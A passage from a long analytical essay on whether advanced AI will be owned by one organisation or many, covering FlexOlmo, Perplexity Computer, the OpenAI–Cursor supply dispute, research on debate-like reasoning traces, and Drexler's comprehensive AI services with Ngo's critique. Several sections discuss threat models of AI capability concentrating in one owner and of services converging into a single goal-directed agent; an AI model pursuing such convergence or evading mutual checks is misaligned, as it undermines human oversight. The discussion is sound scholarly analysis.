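On the five tests, a FlexOlmo expert falls between a DeepSeek expert and an outside supplier. Its owner fully controls its training, but the operator decides how the combined model uses it. The owner chooses the training data, but always trains the expert as a partner for the public model. The expert can work without the other owners' experts, since anyone can combine it with a copy of the public model. It can move to another operator that uses the same public model. The paper does not propose a way to divide the gain, but an operator could measure what each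 expert adds by removing it, which would give the owners a basis for bargaining.

Ai2 simulated the data owners in the published tests, so nobody bargained. Its researchers assembled seven datasets, including news articles, computer code and old Reddit posts, to stand in for private data, and trained all the experts themselves. The month after the release, Ai2 was still looking for participants and hoped for interest from healthcare, government and universities. The tests therefore show that the parts can have separate owners, but they don't show that any organisation wants to take part.

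Akshita Bhagia and Sewon Min, who worked on FlexOlmo, later helped create EMO, whose experts form groups by subject. As in FlexOlmo, the experts are easy to remove, but they don't have separate owners because one developer trains them all together.

### How Perplexity Computer assigns work

Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine, launched Computer in February 2026. A user describes a goal, and an orchestrator breaks the work into pieces and sends each to a suitable agent. According to IBM, the agents work at the same time on remote servers and report back when they finish. The work can run for hours or months. At launch, the system used 19 models, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the orchestrator (Fortune, 2026). The table lists the models' jobs that TechSpot and Fortune reported at the time.

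| Job at launch | Model | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, delegation and coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| Deep research | Gemini | Google |
| Images | Nano Banana | Google |
| Video | Veo 3.1 | Google |
| Quick, light tasks | Grok | SpaceX, through xAI |
| Work with long contexts | ChatGPT 5.2 | OpenAI |

The model assignments change over time. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology consultancy, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex as the model for writing and editing code, but notes that the line-up changes between releases and had grown to 20 or more models by March. The assignments in late 2026 are probably different. Users can also override the router and choose a model themselves.

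Perplexity sets the price users pay. At launch, Computer required a $200-a-month subscription. *Perplexity's AI Runs 19 Models*, a post by the AI company Smallest.ai, reports that Perplexity also charged for tokens for the first time. The model companies set the terms on which Perplexity can use their models.

Perplexity and its suppliers therefore split control over each model in an unusual way. Perplexity decides which model gets a subtask, what tools it has and when it stops. Anthropic controls Claude's weights and decides which uses its terms permit and whether to keep selling to Perplexity. Claude is also the orchestrator, so it assigns work to models from Anthropic's rivals, under rules that Perplexity wrote.

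On the other tests, the models resemble the outside pottery that sells to many glassworks. Their owners trained them for customers in general and can withdraw them, and each model works as a product on its own. Prices determine how the companies divide the gain.

Who gets most of the gain is in dispute. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of Perplexity, wrote that when models specialize, "they just become tools", like a file system or a web browser. Companies that make replaceable tools have little bargaining power. VentureBeat describes Computer as a $20 billion bet that the companies that combine models will capture the value. Model makers could try to capture it themselves by combining their own models. Anthropic already sells a research system that uses only its own models.

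### When a supplier leaves: OpenAI and Cursor

The case of Cursor shows how much power a supplier has. Cursor is a programming tool whose users can choose among models from several companies. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) attributes much of Cursor's early popularity to this neutrality. In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, which makes Cursor, for $60 billion, and completed the purchase on 14 August. SpaceX also owns xAI, which makes the Grok models and competes with OpenAI.

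Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, with a proposed cut-off date of 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, but refused to supply future models in the meantime, including the forthcoming Astra.

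OpenAI justified the decision by citing the conduct of Elon Musk's companies. It said that Twitter broke its contract after Musk bought the company, and that Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, which DeepSeek used to merge its own specialists into one model. When a customer and supplier have different owners, the customer can use distillation to train a replacement for the supplier's model on that model's answers.

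The loss would have been real but limited. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor who now works for SpaceX, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of the tool's user traffic. He had an interest in making the damage look small, and the figure doesn't include developers who would have wanted Astra. Developers could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that this would not have worked for autocomplete or background agents. The European Union's rules on switching between cloud services gave Cursor little help. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that they protect customers who leave a provider, but not when the provider ends the service.

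On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build at the end of the month. On 2 December, the two companies announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the tool and added the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

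OpenAI credited the agreement to technical progress by both teams but gave no details. According to Clubic, TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing, and that SpaceX wanted to keep a popular supplier in a product that had just cost it $60 billion. Neither company has confirmed this.

This kind of dispute could not arise inside Anthropic's research system or DeepSeek-V3. A buyer that took over DeepSeek would also get the model's experts, which have no separate contracts with change-of-owner clauses. OpenAI, by contrast, could threaten to leave, and it obtained new protections before agreeing to stay.

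The same events also gave SpaceX, which already owned a family of models, the tool that developers used to choose among several families. SpaceX then named the tool after its own models. Grok Build's stated policy is to continue supporting other companies' models. But IDC, a market research firm, expected in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal would push programming tools towards closer integration with particular models and strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own tool. The agreement in December removed the immediate cause of that pressure, but OpenAI and SpaceX still sell their own products, Codex and Grok.

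### Why there are several suppliers

Perplexity argues that specialization is the reason to use many suppliers. According to S5 Labs (2026), a technology company that wrote about the launch, Perplexity believes that AI models are specializing and that whoever coordinates them best will win. Its evidence is that two models handled more than 90% of its business customers' tasks in January 2025, and it contends that this has since changed.

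A wider spread of models could also arise because Perplexity offers more models than it used to, it decides where most tasks go, and users like to try new releases. To support its argument, Perplexity would need to show that each model does clearly better than the others at its own kind of task, and that the difference persists when developers release new versions.

The way people use these products suggests that the suppliers are mostly rivals with similar skills. Both Claude and an OpenAI model have written code for Computer. Its Model Council feature sends the same question to several models and combines their answers, which would make little sense if only one could answer it well. Cursor's users could replace OpenAI's models with Claude, Gemini or Grok for the same programming work. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI exist as separate companies because each raised the money to train general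 models, and none depends on the others for a missing skill.

Some of Computer's models are specialists. Veo, for example, does not write reports, but it produces video, which Claude does not. But Google owns the two clearest specialists, Veo and Nano Banana, as well as Gemini, and the six models in the table have only four owners. The number of specialists in a system is therefore a poor guide to the number of owners.

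In FlexOlmo, specialization results from who owns the data. The hospital's expert would be good at medicine because the hospital has medical records that it cannot share. If one company could lawfully hold all the data, it would not need separate owners, and joint training would probably give it a better model. This supports a narrower version of the forecast, in which several parties keep control of AI systems because they control data that others cannot obtain.

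A buyer can want several suppliers even when they are identical and none is specialized. Suppose a job is worth $10 to Perplexity and has two parts, research and coding, each of which costs either of two suppliers $1 to do. If both suppliers can do the whole job, competition pushes the price towards $2, and Perplexity can still finish the job if one of them leaves.

If one supplier can only do research and the other can only write code, losing either one stops the job. Either supplier could then demand as much as $9 when the other charges $1. Perplexity would have a strong reason to train its own model for that part or buy the supplier, much as the larger glassworks in Marx's example made their own melting-pots. Specialization can therefore reduce the number of owners as well as increase it. A company in Perplexity's position that could not afford to do either would have to keep paying the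 specialist, which would remain independent with strong bargaining power.

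## From debate inside a reasoning model to a plural future: Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas

An engineer can count the parts of DeepSeek-V3, Anthropic's research system or Perplexity Computer. Another argument for a plural future starts from the text that a single model writes while it works on a problem. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) report that this text resembles a debate in some models, and they treat that as a sign of how AI will develop. All three belong to Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research team.

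An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in intelligence in which each advance speeds up the next. Writers have usually pictured it as a single machine improving itself until it far surpasses humanity. Evans and colleagues consider this picture "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

### Why the next explosion might be a society

Evans and colleagues argue that each past jump in intelligence came from a new social unit, not from an upgrade to the individual brain. In their account, primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, not because their habitats became harder. Language then let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it in institutions that outlasted their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they served. The primate example fits this argument badly, because the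 hypothesis they cite links larger groups to larger brains.

Large language models continue this sequence, in their view, because the models learn from the written record of people talking to one another. Developers have since trained some models to reason by rewarding correct answers, and the reasoning these models write out has come to read like a discussion in which several voices ask questions, object and check one another. If rewarding accuracy alone produces debate, then debate is probably part of what good reasoning requires. A larger model would have the same requirement, and its developers would have to give it a richer society to think with.

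Agents can already form such societies. An agent with a hard task can start copies of itself, give each copy a subtask and combine the results. A copy that meets a hard subproblem can start copies of its own. Evans and colleagues expect these groups to grow when a problem requires more agents and dissolve once the agents have solved it. People would belong to the groups too, with one person directing many agents or one agent serving many people. Evans and colleagues forecast eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions and eventually trillions of agents, and they compare the growth of intelligence to that of a city.

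That September, two of the three repeated the forecast in a piece for the DeepMind Institute, which belongs to Google's AI company. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model".

### How researchers found the debate

The evidence about debate comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas wrote with three other researchers. (This is not the team of Kim, Gu and colleagues that compared single agents with groups.) The paper examines DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Both are *reasoning models*, which write out long working, or a *reasoning trace*, before they answer.

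R1 and the chat version of DeepSeek-V3 come from the same base model, and QwQ-32B has a similar relative, Qwen-2.5-32B, so the team could compare each reasoning model with an ordinary model of the same size. They collected traces from all of them on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, then counted instances of four kinds of conversational behaviour in the traces. The table gives the difference in the share of traces that contained each behaviour more than once, after adjusting for the problem and the length of the trace.

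| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | +34.5 points | +45.9 points |
| Shifting to another point of view | +21.3 points | +37.8 points |
| Conflict between points of view | no significant rise listed | +29.3 points |
| Reconciling points of view | +19.1 points | +34.4 points |

The missing figure matters because conflict is the behaviour closest to a debate. R1 expressed disagreement, tension or antagonism more often than V3, by 16.2 points.

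On an organic chemistry problem, for example, R1 corrected itself partway through with the words "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene", while V3 went straight ahead and reached a wrong answer. R1 also used more of these behaviours on harder problems.

Gemini also estimated how many speakers each trace seemed to contain, and assigned each speaker a personality and a field of expertise. It found five speakers in the chemistry trace. When R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", Gemini found seven, including one who proposed new wordings and one who objected when a proposal changed the meaning. The LessWrong forum post *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* estimates from one of the study's charts that the reasoning models averaged 2.9 speakers per trace and the other models 1.4.

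To check Gemini's judgement, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from 1,196 transcripts of human debates and ran the text together. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every transcript had at least two speakers, so the check could not show how often Gemini finds several people in a text that one person wrote while changing her mind.

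### What happened when they amplified it

Kim and colleagues next tried to make a model more conversational. They used an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Lasy and colleagues used on experts. Among its 32,768 features they chose one that activates on words such as "Oh!", when a speaker shows surprise. With h as the model's vector for a token, d as the feature's direction and s as a strength that the researchers set, the new vector is:

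h′ = h + s × d

They tested the model on 1,024 puzzles from the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model solved 27.1% of the puzzles at a strength of 0, 54.8% at +10 and 23.8% at −10. All four conversational behaviours rose at +10 and fell at −10.

Doubling is the best case, since the team picked this feature from a list of candidates. They also sampled 300 other conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones, and the average conversational feature raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than the average non-conversational one. Expressions of surprise may be useful mainly because a writer who has just written "Oh!" tends to look again at the previous step. The steered model checked its results against the target about six more times per puzzle, but in the researchers'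 statistical model, checking and similar strategies account for only a little over a fifth of the improvement. According to the LessWrong post, some unknown process inside the model could also have produced both the dialogue and the accuracy.

The training experiments are better evidence. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, on Countdown puzzles with a reward based 90% on the right answer and 10% on its format. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Self-questioning and conflict became more common, although the reward did not favour them, and by step 120 the traces contained two apparent speakers who called themselves "we". Reconciliation barely increased, which the team read as a sign that the approaches competed instead of combining.

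Before this training began, Qwen-2.5-3B had learned from human writing, which is full of conversation. The reward may therefore have strengthened a pattern the model already had. The dialogue would still be useful, but this possibility weakens the idea that the models rediscovered social reasoning for themselves.

Another test compared dialogue with monologue. Before the puzzle training, the researchers gave some copies of the model example solutions written as conversations between two, three or four characters, and gave other copies solutions to the same puzzles written in a single voice. They repeated the test with Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model.

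| Model and training step | Accuracy after dialogue examples | Accuracy after monologue examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

The two versions of Qwen eventually reached almost the same accuracy, while the two versions of Llama did not. Kim and colleagues write that dialogue leads to faster learning and higher final accuracy, but only the Llama results support the claim about final accuracy. They also found that practice with Countdown dialogues helped a model learn to spot false political headlines. They compared this model only with one that had seen no examples, so monologue examples might have helped as much.

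Evans and colleagues go further in *Science*, writing that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of models such as R1. But they amplified or trained dialogue only in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, never in R1 or QwQ-32B. For those two, they estimated from correlations that a little more than 20% of the advantage passed through social behaviours. If a reasoning model solved 80 problems out of 100 and an ordinary one solved 60, the dialogue would explain about 4 of the extra 20. No independent team appears to have published a replication.

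### Many voices, one owner

Researchers also disagree about what the voices are. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace records a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion. According to the LessWrong post, the evidence fits a simpler explanation equally well, that the model repeats certain turns of phrase because it has learned that they help it reason. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, connects the result in his newsletter, *Import AI 444*, to an older view of language models as "simulators", which have to represent other perspectives to predict text. He also wonders why researchers at Google tested no Google models.

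All of these readings describe a single model. A voice in its text is even less independent than an expert in DeepSeek-V3. An engineer can delete an expert or copy its weights, but a voice has no weights of its own, because the whole model produces every line. Each voice begins and ends where Gemini marked it. The training rewarded the final answer, so no voice had a separate goal. A voice cannot work alone or move to another system, and the model's owner keeps whatever the better answers earn. The steering experiment illustrates the owner's control, since changing one number made the model argue with itself more or less.

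The essay's conclusion is about minds that check one another, and such checking usually depends on different interests. A lawyer who rehearses the other side's case will argue better in court, but she works for her client, so the other side still needs its own lawyer. Similarly, the voices in a reasoning trace can catch a mistake in arithmetic or chemistry that the model's owner would want caught, but they don't protect anyone the owner wants to harm.

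Press coverage has sometimes skipped this step. *Nadie los programó para debatir* (2026), an article on the Argentine news site Infobae, presents the study as proof that the intelligence explosion will not happen at a single point and will look like a city rather than a god. It also reports that *Science* published the study, but the journal published the essay.

The experiment could even support the opposite forecast. If a model can get some of the benefit of other minds by simulating a debate, its owner has less reason to consult an outside system.

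### What "plural" covers

Evans and colleagues use the idea of plurality for several different things, and a single company could provide most of them.

| What there is more than one of | Example from the essay | Could one company supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Voices | The debate in a reasoning model's trace | Yes, with one model |
| Agents | An agent that copies itself and delegates | Yes, as Moonshot does with up to 300 subagents |
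| Roles | A judge, an attorney and a jury | Yes, but it would fill every role itself |
| Centres of power | A labour department's AI that audits a corporation's hiring software | No |

A company that ran a million copies of one model would have many voices, agents and roles. Srugim's *מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים*, an Israeli news report whose title means "millions of digital researchers", describes a recent paper on this possibility. The paper's more than 20 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Clark, warn that a single organisation might run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, and that such a lead could give a company or state exceptional economic and military power. The organisation would contain a society of agents, but its lead would also be a step towards a unipolar world.

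It is unclear how capable such a society would be. Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, a guest post on Noah Smith's blog, argues that extra agents mostly add speed and that their benefit on harder problems diminishes very quickly, though he admits that the data are limited. If he is right, copying one model would not cause the kind of intelligence explosion that Evans and colleagues describe. But this would not show that the explosion needs many owners, because rival companies' agents working in parallel would face the same diminishing returns.

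The historical examples do not settle the matter either, because social organisation has produced both larger single units and societies of independent members. Bratton and colleagues count the evolution of multicellular life among the great social transitions. In that transition, cells that had once lived separately became parts of one body and could no longer function independently. The scribe's accounts likewise belonged to the scribe's employer. Language is a better precedent for a multipolar world, since it connected people who could still disagree and separate.

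### The reply from institutions

Evans and colleagues could defend much of their forecast without the experiment. Most AI agents will deal with people, companies, courts and governments that their developer does not control. Somebody will have to decide what these agents may sign, who answers for their mistakes and how to appeal against their decisions. Those problems would exist whether one company owned every model or a hundred did.

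They therefore want developers and governments to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents. Developers now teach models good behaviour largely by training them towards answers that people rate highly. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. Human societies rely more on roles and rules. They say a courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury do, whoever holds those positions.

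They propose similar arrangements for AI. A court's AI could check whether the government's risk assessments meet constitutional standards, and a government's AI could investigate collusion among automated traders. They compare this with the checks and balances of the American constitution and insist that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself.

This reply is a good argument for building institutions, but it would apply in a unipolar world as well as a multipolar one, so it isn't evidence about which one we will get. The courtroom also depends more on ownership than Evans and colleagues suggest. Court rules disqualify a judge who has a stake in the case, because a well-defined role does not protect anyone if one party controls the person who fills it.

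The same problem could affect their proposed audits. If a labour department and the corporation it audits both rented their AI from one developer, that developer could change the model both rely on. The department could do little about it unless it could switch to another supplier, as Cursor's users could turn to Claude or Gemini when OpenAI threatened to leave. The number of independent developers therefore affects how well the institutions work.

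Evans and colleagues also worry that fear of a single supreme mind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". Some policies now under discussion do not depend on that fear. According to Srugim, the paper by Hinton, Bengio and others recommends regular reports on AI research, independent auditors inside companies and limits on how much systems can improve in a given period. Each measure would apply as easily to a company with a million cooperating agents as to one with a single giant model.

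### Singer and Garzino Demo on the value of diverse groups

The University of Pennsylvania philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo reach a similar conclusion without relying on debate inside a model. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), they argue that groups whose members think differently will make the deepest discoveries. They object that companies build, test and advertise single models, and that forecasters wait for "the" first AGI. The engineer Eric Drexler also argues for many AI services, but he starts from the structure of knowledge.

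They claim three benefits for diverse groups. Such groups explore more possible solutions, are slower to settle on a wrong answer, and can include both cautious and daring members. Their best example of a wrong answer is that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Early studies pointed to acid, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept the bacterial hypothesis alive, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that it was right.

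A theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) provides a mathematical basis for the first benefit. It gives conditions under which a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers on a hard enough problem. In an invented example, seven designs stand in a row, worth 10, 20, 15, 12, 30, 25 and 18 points. Agent A looks at the next two designs and moves to the first better one. Agent B looks only at the design three places ahead and moves there if it is better. Both start at the first design.

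- A alone moves to the second design and stops at 20 points, because the next two are worse.
- B alone moves to the fourth design and then the seventh, and stops at 18.
- Two copies of A also stop at 20.
- A and B together reach 30, because B can move on from the second design, where A stops, to the fifth.

B is the weaker agent on its own, but it is a better partner for A than a second A would be, because A and B have different search rules. The pair would still reach 30 if one programmer wrote both rules.

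Singer and Garzino Demo reject mixture-of-experts models as the wrong kind of plurality, because developers train all the experts together towards one objective, so the experts tend to share blind spots. They also consider it insufficient for a model to criticise its own answers, because it has the same gaps in its knowledge when it criticises an answer as when it writes one. By their standard, the debates in DeepSeek-R1's traces are at most a first step, and the essay in *Science* rests partly on a form of plurality that they find inadequate.

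They recommend varying the agents in three ways. Developers can increase the randomness of a model's output, so that copies try different things. They can instruct one copy to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. Or they can use models with different training data or architectures, which should make the models' errors less alike. Only the third method requires more than one model, and even then a single developer can train them, as DeepSeek did when it made separate versions for mathematics, coding and agent tasks.

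One developer could therefore supply every kind of diversity on Singer and Garzino Demo's list. It could also arrange the agents in the ways they suggest, from small teams of equals to artificial "ecosystems" in which some groups publish results, others try to replicate them and artificial funding agencies choose what to support. They say little about who would own such an ecosystem. They write as designers of a community, who decide which members to include and how to reward them.

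A developer might still supply less diversity than it could. Interaction can erode differences, and *When Models Choose the Question* (2026), a study of discussion groups of AI models, cites research in which populations of agents developed shared conventions and biases, as well as work that links dense communication to premature agreement on scientific ideas. Singer and Garzino Demo therefore want some groups kept apart. They point out that a cautious manager agent might suppress a wild hypothesis before anyone could develop it. The owner of the whole ecosystem could do the same by cutting off a group's computing power, but an independent laboratory could carry on with its own money.

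Separate ownership does not guarantee diversity either. Rival companies train similar architectures on much of the same public text, so their models may make similar mistakes. A single developer that built a transformer (the standard design for language models), a system based on formal logic, and a model trained mainly on biology papers might come closer to what Singer and Garzino Demo want than three competitors with similar chatbots.

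## Drexler's case for many specialized AI services

Eric Drexler also expects advanced AI to have many parts, but he argues from what people want AI to do, how they develop it and what it costs to train, rather than from debate or diverse points of view. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, Drexler (2019) objected to the common picture of superintelligence as one machine that pursues its own goals and keeps rewriting itself.

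### General intelligence as a set of services

Drexler describes AI in terms of the *services* it provides, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. Each service performs a bounded task and delivers a result. A translation system might need extensive knowledge of psychology, history and geophysics to translate well, but it would still only turn one text into another.

One of the services is developing new services. If AI systems can build whatever service people ask for next, the collection can eventually do any task, even if no single service can. Drexler calls this *comprehensive AI services*, using "comprehensive" for the same breadth that "general" describes in AGI.

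Drexler expects the collection of AI services to grow out of ordinary research. AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those involved in developing AI. Progress could become extremely fast, but it would come from many separate tools. One might search for better training methods while another designed chips, and neither would have to rewrite itself. In a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah identifies this focus on how AI develops as the core idea of Drexler's report.

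Drexler also argues from the division of labour in companies. A chemical manufacturer needs people who know organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Different people can learn these subjects at the same time because little in one depends on the others. Drexler thinks the same applies to machine learning. A developer who put all four subjects into one opaque system would reproduce the same divisions inside it, where nobody could inspect them.

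To match requests with services, Drexler pictures every possible task as a point in a space where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of that space. Software could turn a request into a vector and compare it with a vector for each service, commonly by *cosine similarity*. For vectors of length 1, this is the same sum of products that a mixture-of-experts router uses to score its experts. Suppose a request to translate a contract has the vector (0.6, 0.8), a translation service has (0.28, 0.96) and an image service has (1, 0). The request goes to the translation service because it scores about 0.94 there and 0.6 with the image service.

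Drexler notes that task matching can connect services that developed inside one system or services that people built independently. The calculation is the same in both cases, so a system that uses it could have one owner or hundreds.

### The cost of one large model

In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler added an argument about cost. He thinks knowledge has a compact core of general principles, surrounded by specialized fields. Each field has its own core and branches, so the number of specialties may grow exponentially with depth. A single model that learned all of them would have to be enormous, and training cost rises faster than model size.

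Training computation, C, is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, N, multiplied by the number of training tokens, T. Larger models also need more text to make good use of their parameters, and the best amount grows in proportion to N. With k and a as constants:

C = k × N × T and T = a × N, so C = k × a × N²

Training a model with 500 billion parameters therefore takes 500², or 250,000, units of computation, while training one with 50 billion takes 50², or 2,500. The computation used to train the large model could instead train 100 of the smaller ones, or 10,000 models with 5 billion parameters each. The 100 models would have 5 trillion parameters in total, ten times as many as the large model, and each would take about a tenth as much computation to run.

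The comparison leaves out the training text. Suppose a model needs 20 training tokens for each parameter. The large model then trains on 10 trillion tokens, and the 100 smaller ones train on 1 trillion each, or 100 trillion in total. If the smaller models all train on different text, their developers have to find ten times as much text as the large model needs. If they train on much of the same text, they learn many of the same things. If 30 billion of each smaller model's 50 billion parameters go to the common core, the 100 models together hold about 2 trillion parameters' worth of distinct knowledge, which is about four times, rather than ten times, what the large model holds.

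Developers can avoid much of this duplicated work by training a general model once and then *fine-tuning* copies of it (training them further on specialist text). But each specialized model then starts from a general model that somebody else may own.

Drexler remarks that mixture-of-experts designs reduce computation by a constant factor without changing how it scales with size. If f is the share of parameters that process each token, the formula becomes:

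C = k × a × f × N²

The constant can be large. DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters for each token. At that share, a 500-billion-parameter model would need 13,750 units, enough for only five or six dense models of 50 billion parameters. If the small models use the same design, the ratio returns to 100, which supports Drexler's point about scaling.

However, the factor stays constant only if developers keep f fixed, and they have been lowering f. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3 but uses only 1.3 times as many per token. If training text grew in proportion to total parameters, training would take about 3.2 times the computation under the formula, compared with 5.7 times under a strict square law. A single model can therefore avoid part of the extra computation that Drexler's argument depends on.

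One company could still own all 100 specialists under the square law, but the law makes it easier for smaller organizations to become owners too. A university that could never afford the large model might be able to afford one specialist at 1% of the price.

Drexler still expects there to be large general models. He writes that "generality itself becomes a specialty", because general models will understand requests, keep track of the context and pass pieces of work to smaller models. One of his examples is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model coordinates 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He compares general models to higher brain centres, to a computer's central processor and to aircraft manufacturers, which, unlike the other two, buy parts from separate companies that specialize in them.

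### Composite AI and many organizations

Drexler firmly argues that advanced AI will be composite. He wrote in 2025 that "AGI won't emerge as a monolithic superintelligence, but as an ecosystem" in which general models coordinate. His arguments about knowledge, cost and the division of labour all support this.

Drexler's 2019 report cites the large mixture-of-experts model by Shazeer and colleagues. Drexler found it striking that the model's experts came to specialize in different parts of understanding text without anyone assigning them roles. But one owner had all of those experts, so the example is evidence for composite AI, not for whether the parts of advanced AI will come from many organizations.

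Drexler is much more cautious about that second conclusion. In the 2019 report, he described automated AI research as "compatible with both strong and weak centralization". Many independent groups were doing AI research at the time, and he thought this could continue. But he expected automation to increase the advantages of private tools, integrated systems and large corporate resources. If progress became very fast and depended on such tools, wide gaps could open between competitors, "effectively centralizing strong capabilities in a leader".

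In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the word "superpower" for an ability, such as hacking or strategy, that substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. Drexler pointed out that only one party can have a given superpower at a time, while any number of parties can have abilities that are enormous by present standards. Whether superintelligent services would give anyone a superpower therefore depends on who else has them. A single company that owned all the services would have a superpower, even if the services were a thousand separate systems.

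Another passage in the report is more favourable to a multipolar world. Drexler found it hard to imagine that one system would ever contain more AI capability than the rest of the world, because so many different technologies and applications were developing. Any system would therefore have peers that could help control it. But he also noted that developers can train and run one architecture any number of times, on different data and for different purposes. Some of these peers could therefore belong to the same company.

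By 2025, Drexler had a stronger reason to expect many organizations to build AI models. Making a good specialist model takes people who can choose the training data, judge the results and recognize mistakes, and more of them work in hospitals, universities and engineering departments than in AI companies. Fine-tuning services and AI assistants now make it easier for them to build models themselves. Drexler imagines cardiologists creating a cardiology model and gradually extending it to medical images and the heart's electrical behaviour. He also quotes the founder of DeepSeek, who anticipates "specialized companies providing foundation models and services".

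The reason resembles the one behind FlexOlmo, with scarce skills in place of private data. How long it holds depends on how good AI becomes at the specialists' part of the work. Drexler suggests that AI systems may eventually identify missing specialities, create the training data, train the models and connect them to existing systems. An AI company with such tools would need the cardiologists less, except where they control data that it cannot obtain or generate.

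Drexler also has a safety reason to want several organizations. Engineers check complicated designs by seeking rival proposals and independent reviews, and he thinks diverse AI systems could check one another in the same way. But this argument doesn't show that companies will arrange themselves that way.

### Would the services merge into one agent?

In *Comments on CAIS* (Comprehensive AI Services), Richard Ngo (2019), who had discussed Drexler's ideas with him several times, called them important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. According to a machine-written abstract of the post, Ngo broadly agrees that AI services will surpass people in many areas before any single superhuman AI exists, but he thinks Drexler underestimates how far the services will converge into something like one agent with its own goals. He adds that the services model might describe the first stage of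 development well and still be a poor guide to the period when AI becomes truly dangerous.

A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a LessWrong post, goes further, rejecting the prediction of millions of AIs and expecting "one huge system that acts as a unified entity".

Drexler's model includes a service that coordinates the others and gives users a single interface. If that coordinator also kept a long-term memory and ran a year-long project, a user could not easily tell the collection from one agent. Drexler replies that a system of many parts need not have a single overall goal, and that people have good reasons to keep the important decisions for themselves. Speed matters in a battle or a fast market, but strategic decisions usually leave time to compare several AI proposals and choose one.

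Drexler concedes part of the objection. He expects somebody to create AGI unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents. He hopes that powerful services will arrive first and help contain the agents that follow. Drexler and Ngo therefore agree about much of the early sequence of events but disagree about whether the services will stay separate afterwards.

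That disagreement does not settle who will own the services. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | One owner | Several owners |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate services** | A company sells its own translation, coding and research systems | A customer buys each service from a different company |
| **Services that act as one agent** | A company runs a single goal-directed system built from its own parts | Agents from several companies combine and pursue a common aim |

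If Ngo is right about convergence and one company owns the parts, the result is close to the single superintelligence that Drexler set out to replace. If Drexler is right, the services stay separate, though one company may still own them all.

One of Drexler's other predictions could make separate ownership harder. He expects models to exchange vectors directly instead of text, which would let them convey more meaning. Small added networks can connect models from different developers, but a supplier that exchanges vectors would need a new connection for every system it joined, whereas one that exchanges text can serve a new customer immediately. Closer cooperation would then make leaving a system harder.

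### Routing as a way to spread power

In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) recommend a system of specialized models partly because they want to weaken the largest AI companies. Several of them work at Martian, which develops software for routing requests between models, so they have a commercial interest in the proposal.

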